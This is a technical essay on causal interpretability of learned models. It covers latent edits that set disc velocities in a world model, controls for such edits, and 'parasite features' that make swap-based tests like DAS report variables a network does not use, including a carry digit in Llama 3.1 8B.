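A test that tracks the ball must also read its velocity, because an intervention on position should leave velocity unchanged. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined how well three world models (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) represent simple mechanical systems, such as a pendulum and a pole on a cart. They trained nonlinear probes and compared their errors with those of a control probe trained on shuffled values. Position errors were mostly 0–7% of the control's, while velocity errors were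 3–22%. Models that received images did worse on velocity than models that received the physical state directly, since a single image does not show speed.

A world model can also encode the current state accurately but predict poorly how it changes. The researchers call a world model faithful if it keeps all the information about the physical state, and if predicting the next latent state gives the same result as stepping the real system and encoding the new observation. In one demonstration, they gave a planner the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise to the simulated motion. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the planner performed worse.

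TD-MPC2 shows the same gap in a trained model. On the cart and pole, its latent predictions ten steps ahead had an R² of 97% when it received the physical state, but only 30% when it received images. Adding the true velocities to the images raised this to 81%, but the model's reward changed little. None of the three models solved its tasks by modelling the dynamics faithfully. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used deliberately simple systems and present these failures as counterexamples, without claiming that every world model has the same faults.

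*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a related failure when something changes in the environment itself. On a simulated running robot, the quantity of interest could be read well from the latent state of one model, LeWorldModel. But the model's predictions of how a change would affect that quantity were worse than always guessing the average effect (a negative R²). This extreme failure did not appear in a second model, PreJEPA, and was not consistent across training runs on another task, but predictions of the effects still fell short there.

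If an experimenter edits the ball's position in the model's internal state and the model predicts the wrong position five frames later, the error could come from the edit or from the model's own dynamics. To separate these causes, the experimenter can change the ball's position in the real game, give the model the resulting frames, and check how well it predicts what follows without any edit. If those predictions are wrong, even a perfect edit would give a planner the wrong consequences.

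## One edit that redirects a model of two colliding objects

Liu and Chen ran most of such a test in 2026, in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, using a much simpler world than Breakout. Their model predicts the motion of two colliding discs. They edited its latent state once to change a disc's velocity, let the model run for 12 steps, and compared its predictions with a simulation in which the disc had the new velocity. Most velocity edits led to predictions that matched the simulation, but random edits and edits aimed at the wrong disc did not. Edits to a disc's position also failed this comparison.

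### Two discs in a box

The discs move in a square box and bounce off each other and the walls, with no randomness. Each disc has two position coordinates and two velocity components, so eight numbers describe the whole situation. The model receives these numbers with a little noise at steps 0 to 4 and again at step 7, when the edit happens. After that it predicts without further input. Its latent state consists of 192 numbers.

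Each request changes one velocity component of one disc by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, up or down. A step lasts 0.25 time units, so 12 steps last 3. If the disc hits nothing, the largest change leaves it 0.264 × 3 ≈ 0.79 from where it would otherwise have been after 12 steps, about three times its radius.

To find the true effect, Liu and Chen take the simulator's state at step 7, change the one component, and run the simulator forward. The changed and original runs share the same past and observation noise. The change is a do-intervention that sets a variable once. At step 7 the positions and the other velocities keep their values, and afterwards the laws of motion determine all positions and velocities.

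Half of the model's training runs contained a velocity change of this kind, so the model learned from interventions, which ordinary logs do not contain.

Liu and Chen scored contact-free and contact cases separately, so an edit that works only for free motion cannot pass by doing well on average. In contact-free cases, no disc touches anything during the 12 steps, with or without the change. In contact cases, the original run includes a contact and the change noticeably alters what follows.

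### Checking the model before the edit

To tell errors of the edit from errors of the model itself, Liu and Chen ran three checks first:

1. Let the model predict an ordinary run, with no change.
2. Give the model the new velocity as its normal observation at step 7, then let it predict the rest.
3. Take the difference between the latent states of these two runs at step 7, add it to the latent state of the ordinary run, and confirm that the predictions match those of the second check.

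The second check tests whether the model can predict the changed future when it receives the change in the normal way. The third tests only the software that inserts the edit. Three models, trained from scratch after Liu and Chen had fixed their method, passed all three checks in both kinds of case. In the first two checks, at least 92.2% of cases met the accuracy limits, above the required 80%.

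The second check gives the model an altered observation. In a test involving a shutdown button, this could lead the model to infer that the operator is worried. It doesn't cause that problem here because nothing inside the box caused the velocity changes in training.

### From 1,024 differences to four directions

To build the edit, Liu and Chen collected 1,024 pairs of runs that differed only in one velocity component at step 7. For each pair, they subtracted the latent state of the original run from that of the changed run.

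They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that accounts for as much of these differences as possible, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They kept the first few directions and fitted a linear map that computes how far to move along each one. The map's inputs are the eight numbers that describe the discs and four numbers for the requested velocity changes. With four directions u1 to u4 and the map's outputs c1 to c4, the edit is

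edited state = z + c1·u1 + c2·u2 + c3·u3 + c4·u4

The researchers applied the map once, at step 7. Its inputs do not include the latent state of the changed run or anything that happens later.

The two runs in each pair have the same past, so subtracting their states isolates the effect of the new velocity. This avoids the mistake of the engineer who subtracted the average state with the button up from the average with the button down. That difference also included the operator's worry, because worry and button presses are correlated.

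The edit was also less likely to pass for the wrong reason than one from DAS, which adjusts an edit until the network's output is right. Liu and Chen fitted their map only to latent states at step 7. They did not train it to make predictions for later steps correct, although they did use those predictions to decide how many directions to keep.

Liu and Chen tried 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32 directions on three development models, and four was the smallest number that passed. The result was the same when they replaced the map's output with the true latent difference, reduced to the chosen directions. One or two directions therefore failed because they were too few to represent the change, and a better map would not have helped. Four makes sense because the requests involve four velocity components, but Liu and Chen do not claim that each direction stands for one component. The result also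 does not mean that the model's whole state has only four dimensions.

### Twelve steps without help

A case passed only if the model's decoded predictions met five limits:

- The edited velocity component is close to its true new value at step 7.
- Quantities that depend on several coordinates, such as the distance between the discs, are also right at step 7.
- All positions and velocities stay close to the simulator's over the next 12 steps.
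- None of the seven coordinates that the request leaves alone is far off at step 7.
- The predicted motion follows the simulator's laws, with no overlapping discs and no disc outside the box.

To pass, a model had to succeed in at least 80% of cases of each kind, and the controls had to behave as expected. The researchers decided in advance that two of the three new models had to pass.

| New model | Contact-free cases passed | Contact cases passed |
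|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Models 1 and 2 succeeded. Model 3 failed on the contact-free cases, even though free motion is simpler to predict than a collision.

In contact-free cases, the accuracy limits allow the edited velocity to be wrong by about 0.15, an error larger than two of the three requested changes. The other limits are loose enough that an accurate rollout with *no edit* would also pass for those two sizes, though not for a change of 0.264. If the three sizes were equally common, doing nothing could score up to 67%. Model 3's 71.1% is therefore weak evidence that the edit works, while model 2's 100% is strong evidence.

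Liu and Chen also tested the edit at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, using the directions and map from step 7 unchanged. Two of the three models passed at each step.

They then requested changes to both velocity components of the same disc, although they had fitted the map only to changes in one. The table gives the median, across three models, of the share of 101 new cases that passed.

| Velocity changes in training | New velocities given as an observation | True latent difference, reduced to four directions | Edit from the map |
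|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 97.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| One or both components | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% |

The first row is the harder test, because neither the map nor the model had learned from two-component changes. Its score of 90.1% is good evidence that the edit sets velocity in general and does not just reproduce the kinds of change used to build it.

The edit worked even though the model does not simply add the two changes. When the model observed both new velocities, the change in its latent state differed from the sum of the two separate changes. In rescaled coordinates, the gap was about 50–60% of their average length. An edit can evidently lead to the right future without reproducing the exact latent state that an observation would have caused.

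### Edits that should fail

Liu and Chen compared the intended edit with several alternatives that should not produce the requested future. Each alternative tests a different explanation for an apparent success.

- *No edit.* If the unedited model passes, the requested change is too small for the test to detect, or the limits are too loose.
- *A random edit of equal size.* If this passes, the test responds to any disturbance of the latent state, or the model ignores disturbances and the limits are loose enough to hide the difference.
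- *The wrong object.* The researchers send the same kind of request to the other disc. If this passes, the edit may only tell the model that something has sped up, without specifying which disc.
- *The wrong time.* They apply the edit at a different step from the one requested. If this passes, the test does not show that the change happened at the intended moment.

In the wrong-time control, only the edit moved to a new step. In the successful reuse at steps 5 to 9, the request moved along with the edit, so the correct future changed too.

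For velocity, random edits missed the target in all three new models, and the other three controls also gave the required results. For two-component requests, Liu and Chen added an edit to the right disc with the right size but the wrong direction of velocity change, and it also failed to produce the requested future.

The wrong-object control is more demanding than the random one. A random edit can fail simply because it hardly affects the predictions, which may be true of most directions in a 192-dimensional space. A wrong-object edit uses directions known to move a disc, so it fails only if the test can distinguish the two discs.

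### Position edits that passed without working

Liu and Chen repeated the experiment on the three development models, this time editing position. They shifted one coordinate of one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 and left all velocities unchanged. The intended edit met the raw accuracy criterion in every model at every shift size, so the result would look perfect by that criterion alone.

The unedited model and a random edit of equal size also passed in every case. The comparison with the wrong object and the overall specificity criterion both failed in all three models at every size. The raw passes were therefore no evidence that the edit had moved the disc.

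An unedited rollout seems to have passed the position test because omitting the edit causes only a small error. A disc that starts 0.20 from its correct position and hits nothing stays 0.20 away for all 12 steps. The test divides this error by a typical spread of about 0.65, giving 0.31. Only one of the eight coordinates is wrong, so the root-mean-square error over all eight is 0.31/√8 ≈ 0.11. The limit for velocity edits in contact-free cases was 0.29. If the position test used a similar limit, an unedited rollout would pass easily. Velocity changes are easier to detect because their effect on position grows with every step.

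The position edit may also have failed because it could not move the disc, or because the model predicts badly after a sudden jump in position, since its training included sudden changes only in velocity. Larger shifts would make the test more sensitive, and giving the model the shifted position as an observation would show whether it can predict the result. Liu and Chen conclude only that this edit did not meet their standard, not that the model lacks information about position or that no edit could set the position.

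### Where the edit goes

The velocity edit changes the latent state along four directions. In a sequel, *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) asked whether the change stays within those directions as the model runs. At each step, they subtracted the latent state of the unedited run from that of the edited run and calculated how much of the difference's squared length lay within the original four directions.

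They also calculated where the model's dynamics should carry those directions. They used the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in each number of the current latent state changes every number in the next one. Multiplying the four directions by each step's Jacobian in turn produces four new directions. The calculation uses only the unedited run, so the edit's actual path cannot affect the result.

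| Share of the difference lying in | After 1 step | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The original four directions | 0.8–13.7% | 1.4–10.6% |
| The directions carried forward by the dynamics | 86.9–97.4% | 87.8–98.3% |

*Ranges over three models.*

A difference in a random direction would have, on average, 4/192 ≈ 2% of its squared length in any four chosen directions. After a single step, the change is still concentrated in a few directions, but the original directions contain little of it, and in some models no more than chance.

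A toy model shows how an edit can keep its effect after the change has moved out of the direction where it was made. The model's latent state has two slots. The first receives new information about a disc's velocity, the second stores the velocity from earlier steps, and the decoder adds the two. At each step, the model adds the first slot to the second and empties the first. For a disc with velocity 0.3, the state is (0, 0.3). Adding 0.1 to the first slot gives (0.1, 0.3), and one step later the state is (0, 0.4). The decoded velocity is 0.4 both times, but none of the change remains in the first slot.

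Liu and Chen's model works in a similar way. An observation directly affects only 16 of the 192 numbers for each disc, and it affects the rest of the latent state at the next step. At step 7, two runs with the same past can therefore differ only in those numbers. The edit also starts in those numbers, and one step later the model's own dynamics have spread the change to other parts of the state.

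The carried-forward change also produces most of the original edit's improvement by itself. Chen and Liu took the unedited run at a later step, added only the change that the Jacobians predicted, and let the model continue. They scored the result on a scale where 0 means no improvement over the unedited run and 1 means as much improvement as the original edit. Across nine models, the 18 median scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.03, and 17 of them were above 0.85.

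The full test also required measurable effects and three controls: an edit with its sign reversed, an edit to the wrong disc, and an edit of equal size in a different direction within the same four dimensions. Seven of ten models passed. Of the other three, one failed the initial check of its predictions, and two failed the requirements on measurable effects and controls.

An LSTM, a second kind of recurrent network, gave similar results. Its latent state has 384 numbers and no separate parts for the two discs, and the edit needed six directions. The carried-forward directions contained 93.6–99.7% of the change. However, the researchers computed this edit from the true latent difference, which they could obtain only by running the model on the changed observation. The result therefore supports the finding about how an edit carries forward, but does not show that someone could set a new velocity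 without already knowing that difference.

The Jacobian calculation assumes that the model responds in proportion to small changes. Chen and Liu tested a single linear prediction of the full edit's effect on the next eight steps. The error was 19–42% of the actual effect in cases without contact and 62–116% in cases with contact. Predicting no effect at all would give an error of 100%. Where a change ends up therefore depends on the size of the edit and on what the discs do, especially when they collide.

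### Holding a velocity fixed

All these edits set a velocity once. Peters, Bauer and Pfister (2020), in *Causal models for dynamical systems*, write this kind of intervention as do(x₀ := c), which replaces a variable's starting value. To hold the variable at c, they add a second intervention, do(dx/dt := 0), which replaces the law for how it changes. After a single edit, a collision may change the disc's velocity again, and a correct model will predict that. If its velocity were held, the disc would go through the collision without slowing down or turning, as though it were infinitely heavy.

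Holding a variable fixed also stops its own past values from influencing it. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* states that such an intervention removes every arrow into the variable, including its arrow to itself. In a latent state, the old value can still influence the variable through any part of the state that stores it.

This makes it risky to repeat the same edit at every step. In the toy model, the first edit raises the velocity from 0.3 to 0.4, and the second slot then stores 0.4. Adding 0.1 to the first slot again gives 0.5, then 0.6, so the disc accelerates. Overwriting the first slot with the target of 0.4 is no better, since the state becomes (0.4, 0.4) and the decoded velocity 0.8. The correct value for the first slot is

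0.4 − (value in the second slot)

This is 0 while the disc moves freely. If a collision changes the stored velocity to −0.2, it is 0.6.

In the real model, an engineer who monitored only the original four directions would find the change almost gone after one step. They might think it had worn off and add it again, although the first edit was still affecting the predictions. To hold the velocity at a target value, they would need to decode it at every step and compute a new edit to correct any remaining difference. That edit has to depend on the current latent state, because the same vector can have a different effect at each step.

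Neither paper tested repeated edits. Reusing one map worked at steps 5 to 9, which suggests that a map can be used several times, but the model had just received an observation at each of those steps. No observation arrives in the middle of a rollout, and the parts of the latent state that normally take in observations contain the model's own predictions instead. A map fitted just after an observation may not work on such a state.

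The same applies to a planner that has to hold a shutdown button up or down throughout a rollout. Unless the button latches, the planner has to correct the latent state at every step without repeating a push that is still having an effect.

### A do-intervention where backtracking has little appeal

Liu and Chen's results best support the third of the four requirements for a do-intervention, that effects follow by the usual mechanisms. After one edit at step 7, the model's predictions were largely correct for 12 steps, including collisions, even though the edit had not been trained on those steps. Writing the answer into the output could not have done this. The sequel adds some evidence from inside the model. After the edit, the directions to which the model's next eight steps were most sensitive moved towards the corresponding directions in a run where the model was given the new velocity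 as an observation. The shift was clear in two models and very small in a third.

The first requirement, that the variable takes the set value, has weaker support because the limit on the edited velocity was so loose. Two checks, a separate limit and the wrong-object control, tested the fourth requirement, that everything else stays the same. But the model's design makes this requirement easier to meet, because observations of the two discs enter separate parts of the latent state.

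The tests are weakest on the second requirement, that the variable's causes are unaffected. A model that backtracked might treat a faster disc as the result of an earlier collision, in which the other disc must have lost speed. If two equal discs met head-on and one gained 0.132, the other lost 0.132. The limit on the other velocities in contact-free cases was between 0.12 and 0.14, so it would often miss such an error, though it would catch the error for a change of 0.264.

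The training data also gave the model no basis for backtracking, because Liu and Chen made the velocity changes independently of anything in the box. They trained some other models on ordinary runs alone but did not test latent edits on them. When given two new velocities as an observation, these models still passed in 88.1% of cases, although their errors at the last step were 3.6 times as large as those of models trained on both kinds of change.

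Even a successful edit to the disc model would be limited evidence about a shutdown button. The discs' positions and velocities completely determine their future, so ordinary runs already contain what a model needs to predict the effect of a new velocity. In the shutdown case, the operator's worry let ordinary logs fit two conflicting causal models, and nothing in the box has a similar effect.

The world is also much easier than the one a planner would face. It has two objects and no randomness, and the model receives velocities as numbers rather than having to infer them from images. All actions are zero, so no agent ever responds to the change. The map that computes the edit receives the true positions and velocities from the simulator, while a planner would have to rely on its model's estimates.

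Yao and colleagues tried a version of Liu and Chen's method on their three image-based world models, with little success. Across the nine pairings of model and task, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.17 to +0.81 percentage points in the edited frame, and from −0.10 to +1.09 points on average over the next eight frames. The method beat the reference edit in only one pairing, DreamerV3 on Cartpole.

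This was not a direct replication. The edits had to correct wrong predictions instead of making a requested change, and Yao and colleagues fitted them to 15 to 36 examples per task, whereas Liu and Chen used 1,024 pairs. Yao and colleagues also trained another kind of edit on its effects over the next four steps, not just on the edited frame. This improved its lasting effect somewhat, most clearly for DIAMOND on Cartpole.

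## A carry digit that passes the swap test without being used

Liu and Chen computed their velocity edit from pairs of runs, without training it to make later predictions correct. DAS does train for this, learning a subspace from the results of swaps. Such training can produce an edit that gives the predicted output in nearly every swap even though the network doesn't use the variable the edit is supposed to set.

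Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found what seems to be a carry digit that passes the swap test without being used. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. In 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so 1 is carried to the tens, while 18 + 11 has no carry. If the model has a variable for the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers trained an edit that reliably makes such changes. They then removed the directions used in the edit from the model's activations, and the model still added almost as well as before.

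They call such a result a parasite feature. The edit reads one direction that separates the inputs correctly and writes to another that steers the output, but the network itself doesn't connect the two.

### Men, women and verbs

The idea comes from a thought experiment about a language model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The model is given an extra neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior doesn't change. Swaps can still make it look as though the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural.

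Suppose the network's state is just two numbers, x and y, where x is the unused gender neuron. The network outputs "are" if y is above 0 and "is" otherwise. All the test sentences have singular subjects, so y is always −1. The state (x, y) is (−1, −1) for a man and (1, −1) for a woman, and the network outputs "is" for both. The false hypothesis is that men take "is" and women take "are".

We now describe each state by the coordinates (x + y, x) and align the first coordinate with gender. We recover x as the second coordinate and y as the first minus the second.

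| Base | Source | Base in new coordinates | After the swap | Back in (x, y) | Verb | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, 1) | are | are |
| Woman | Man | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | (1, −3) | is | is |
| Man | Another man | (−2, −1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | is | is |
| Woman | Another woman | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | is | are |

Both swaps between a man and a woman fit the false hypothesis. Since y is the same in both states, the difference in x + y equals the difference in x. The swap holds x fixed, so y changes by that whole difference.

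The last row shows the mistake, because swapping one woman's state for another's leaves the network's output as "is". An experimenter who tested only pairs of different genders would report an IIA of 100%.

Swaps within a class expose the mistake only because this network departs from the hypothesis even when it isn't edited. Suppose instead that a network adds correctly. Let z be the tens part of the sum with any carry already included (9 for 91), and let x be 1 if there was a carry and −1 if not. A third number, y, is normally 0. The network outputs z + 1 if y is above 1, z − 1 if y is below −1, and z otherwise. Replacing x + y with its value from another sum, while holding x and z fixed, sets y to 2 or −2 when the two sums differ in their carry and leaves it at 0 when they don't. Every swap gives the predicted answer even though no later step uses x.

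### When such a map exists

Sutter and colleagues prove that such an invertible linear map exists under three conditions. Each condition involves a state's position along some direction, measured from zero.

1. *Steering.* One direction controls the output. States beyond a threshold δ_steer give the output that the hypothesis predicts for value 1, and states beyond −δ_steer give the output for value 0.
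2. *Discrimination.* Another direction separates the inputs, with one class beyond δ_disc and the other beyond −δ_disc.
3. *Separation.* The two directions are not parallel, and

gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 × δ_disc)

"Gap" is the smallest distance between any state and a steering threshold, and "max" is the largest distance from zero along the steering direction. "Spread" is the largest difference between two states of the same class along the discriminating direction.

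The inequality guarantees that some scaling factor k makes the edit work. The edit multiplies the difference between source and base along the discriminating direction by k, then moves the base that far along the steering direction. If the two states are from different classes, they differ by more than 2 × δ_disc, and the move has to take even the most distant state across the threshold, so k must be at least the right-hand side. If they are from the same class, they differ by at most the spread, and the move must not cross a threshold, so k must be below the left-hand side.

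Nothing in the conditions requires the network to connect the two directions. They may be perpendicular and concern entirely different things.

The theorem also requires the unedited network to give the answers the hypothesis predicts. The network with men and women meets all three stated conditions once the states within each class differ slightly, but no map can make it pass, because swapping a woman's state with itself leaves the verb at "is". For swaps within a class, the proof shows only that the output stays the same, and that output is correct only if the original was. So strictly speaking, the theorem can apply to a network that adds correctly but not to the gender example.

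A second theorem covers rotations, the maps that DAS normally uses. Its conditions are stricter because a rotation has to read and write along the same direction and cannot amplify a difference. In the gender example, the best rotation moves y only from −1 to 0, and the verb stays "is". If the neuron held −3 and 3, the same rotation would move y to 2 and both swaps between classes would work. An unused feature can pass the swap test under ordinary DAS too, if it is strong enough.

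### Parasites in trained language models

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole state, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. The swap replaces one of those two coordinates.

They first trained it on the false gender hypothesis, with sentences such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". The edits worked in the language model Pythia-1B and in two others. At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the edits multiplied the odds of the verb form that the hypothesis predicts by about 17, compared with 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium the rotation did as well, with a factor of about 13 compared with 12 for the more flexible edits, so the extra flexibility isn't always needed.

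In another task, Llama classified short reviews, such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", as positive or negative. Copying in the topic of a breakfast review with the same adjectives should not affect the judgement. But an edit trained to link food with "negative" and entertainment with "positive" multiplied the odds of the linked word by about 37. The test used no nouns or adjectives from training.

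Nobody would seriously propose these hypotheses, so the false results are harmless. But the carry digit is a natural part of an algorithm for addition, and a benchmark for interpretability methods lists it as a variable that Llama might use. Rotations had failed to find it in Llama, but the more flexible map succeeded, most clearly at layer 20.

The map could make the carry worth almost anything, which is the strongest reason to distrust this success. Sutter and colleagues retrained the map so that a carry changed the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, and at least 96.6% of the edits worked in every case. A high IIA for a carry worth 10 is hardly evidence that the model uses one, because the IIA would be just as high for a carry worth 7. These results don't show that Llama has no real carry either, since a flexible map might attach a real one to the wrong output.

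They also mapped the two-dimensional space that the edit uses by moving test prompts to points across it and recording how the output changed. In a control task, subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region where the model produced the matching verb form. In the carry task, sums with and without a carry both lay in one region where the answer stayed the same. One diagonal separated the two classes, and moving along the other raised or lowered the answer by 10. Similarly, both classes in the gender task lay in the region for singular verbs.

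This diagnostic is useful but leaves some room for judgement. If two directions are perpendicular, that suggests the network doesn't connect them, but a parasite may also combine two directions that overlap. Sutter and colleagues define parasites as combinations of "causally independent" directions and admit that they use the term informally. English grammar makes it obvious that gender and verb number are independent. A carry and a change of 10 are closely related, so that case has to be judged by the model's behaviour.

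### Removing the subspace

If Llama relied on the two directions to add, removing them should cause errors. Sutter and colleagues deleted the part of the layer 20 state that lies in the learned subspace and let the model continue.

| Removed at layer 20 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The learned subspace | 98.8% |
| Random two-dimensional subspaces (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

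The loss is slightly larger than for random subspaces, but much smaller than a missing carry should cause. With random digits, 45% of sums have a carry, so a model that lost the variable and never carried would get nearly half its answers wrong. By contrast, switching off the 28 neurons described in *Arithmetic in the Wild* made the same model get most sums wrong.

Sutter and colleagues caution that a small loss is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use a subspace, because other work has found that language models can compensate for missing components. A second copy of the carry elsewhere in the state would also keep the loss small.

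If Llama does most of the addition around layer 18, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* suggests, a carry might still be readable at layer 20 after the model had used it. Removing it at layer 20 would then do little damage. The result applies only to this subspace at this layer, and Sutter and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model represents a carry in some non-linear form.

The removal test cannot be used on the gender task because Pythia never chose verbs by gender, so there is no performance to lose.

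### The earlier dispute over subspace illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a narrower form of the problem. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

- h1 = x, which has no effect on the output
- h2 = 0 for every input, although other values would affect the output
- h3 = x, which carries the signal

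The output is 2 × h2 + h3. The hidden units (h1, h2, h3) are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 changes the base's hidden units to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if h3 had been swapped, although h3 is still 1.

Makelov and colleagues then found the effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. When a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and stops just after "John gave some milk to", the model fills in "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to pick the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

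DAS still found a direction there that appeared to hold the position of the names. The researchers compared it with a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its results to.

| Swapped activations | Feed-forward part of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
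| Everything at the site | −8% | 123.6% |

*Average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the preference reverses.*

The next weights multiply the "disconnected part" by zero, so it cannot affect the output by itself. For the residual stream, the researchers counted only the weights of three heads known to read the position. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and swapping all the activations had no useful effect. DAS could find a stronger direction there even after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

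The direction in the residual stream passed all these checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the later heads are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and the earlier heads write to it. So the researchers could trace the variable from where the model computes it to where it is used.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that the test with the disconnected part would also reject the correct direction, h3. The weights from the three hidden units to the output are (0, 2, 1), and the part of h3 that lies along these weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the output changes by 20% of the intended amount.

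That figure depends on keeping the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction using a vector of length 1, which gives an output of 5, the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the loss in this example, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss larger. Their broader point still holds, because the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. This network has only one output, so all directions that affect it share the same connected part, and the test cannot distinguish the two directions here at either length. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the next weights produce 768 numbers.

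Wu and colleagues also object that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that later weights don't pass on, so a disconnected part isn't suspicious by itself. They also argue that the search for a direction in the feed-forward part failed, because the direction it found had an IIA of at most 4.2% on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components contribute to the answer, so three that each remove half of the preference would together change it.

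Wu and colleagues have the better argument about the low IIA, since anyone who required a high score would have rejected that direction. The carry in Llama is a harder case for them because its score is high. The test for a disconnected part might not detect it either, because a parasite can read a direction that the network uses for something else, as a language model uses gender to choose between "he" and "she".

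A deeper disagreement is about what counts as using a variable. In the gender example, the verb depends on y, which is the first new coordinate minus the second. One could say that the network uses both coordinates and that their effects always cancel, so the swap has revealed something true about the network. But what the swap reveals applies only to states in which the effects no longer cancel, and the network never reaches such a state on the test sentences without an edit.

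### Any algorithm in any network

The maps so far could only rotate or stretch the space of activations. A year before the work on parasites, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that maps without any such restriction can align every algorithm for a task with every network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
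2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own.
5. The network already solves the task.

A network that computes "a and b" shows why this works. It has four inputs and therefore four states. Suppose a map gives each state a two-part label, and a swap combines the first part of the source's label with the second part of the base's. There are 16 combinations, and only four of them belong to real inputs. The map can send each of the other 12 to any activations, so it can act as a lookup table that sends each one to activations producing the answer the hypothesis predicts. The four real combinations have to return to their own states, so the network must already give the right answers for those inputs.

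In experiments, a flexible non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on the task with Mary and John even in language models with *random* weights, which cannot do the task and so violate the theorem's fifth assumption. As training progressed in a model with 410 million parameters, simpler maps became good enough, but linear ones came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

Linear maps can't always be trusted either, because some networks store variables non-linearly and a linear map would miss those variables. The dilemma in the title is that nobody has a principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow the map.

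The alignments on random networks generalized poorly, with low IIA on names not used in training.

### Does prediction on new inputs separate the cases?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the proof and its consequence. If an unrestricted map gives complete control over a network in terms of an algorithm, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they argue that such a claim need not explain anything. In their view, a good explanation should predict how the system will behave in new circumstances, which requires the algorithm to work through parts that are "native" to the system.

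Their example is a child who judges whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child really uses this algorithm and can tell up from down, the child should also be able to do the task with arrows in place of faces. A map that only stored the original cases would give no prediction about arrows.

The standard works well against the alignments on random networks, which failed on new names. (Geiger and colleagues also describe the unrestricted maps as too hard to learn in practice. That was true of one algorithm in the 2025 experiments, where IIA stayed near 50%, but not of the others.)

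Testing on new inputs works less well against parasites. The edit that linked food with "negative" succeeded on nouns and adjectives it had never been trained on. Makelov and colleagues also tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. A parasite needs only a direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and both can work on new inputs. Testing on a new kind of task, as in the transfer from months to numbers, is probably better.

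Geiger and colleagues also give three criteria for when part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The second criterion would rule out parasites if "use" meant use in the system's ordinary operation. But they judge use after the map has redefined the variables, and parasites then seem to qualify.

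In one of the paper's examples, a circuit for the matching task has one part that records whether the two shapes match and a second that holds the final answer, which the output copies. Nothing else in the circuit uses the first part. After a suitable change of variables, the circuit still counts as combining two separate judgements, because "setting" the first judgement also changes the part that holds the final answer. Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements this computation, but grant that this may not explain how the circuit works. Requiring native parts would exclude the example, but the paper doesn't define "native" precisely, and linearity cannot be the definition if parasites arise under linear maps.

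The third criterion suggests a more practical test, which uses the network's own mistakes. Llama gets nearly 1% of the sums wrong. If it uses the carry that the edit reads, a wrong reading in an unedited run should tend to come with an answer that is off by 10. If it doesn't use that carry, wrong readings should have no such effect.

### What a high IIA needs beside it

The most direct addition is to check whether the variable changes the activation along the steering direction without an edit. In the gender example, y is −1 for both men and women, so a real change of gender never produces the change that the edit makes. Network B, the adder that passed the swap test, passes this check too, because different values of x + y produce different values of h1, which change the output. The name direction in GPT-2's residual stream also passes, since it separates the two kinds of sentence and closely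 matches what the later heads read.

Decoding the variable after the edit cannot replace this check. A probe on x would catch the map in the table, which leaves x at −1 when it "sets" a man to a woman. But it would miss the parasite made from the coordinates x and y − x. Swapping the first coordinate turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), so the probe outputs "woman" and the verb changes to "are". To expose this parasite, the experimenter has to set x alone and hold y at −1, which leaves the verb as "is".

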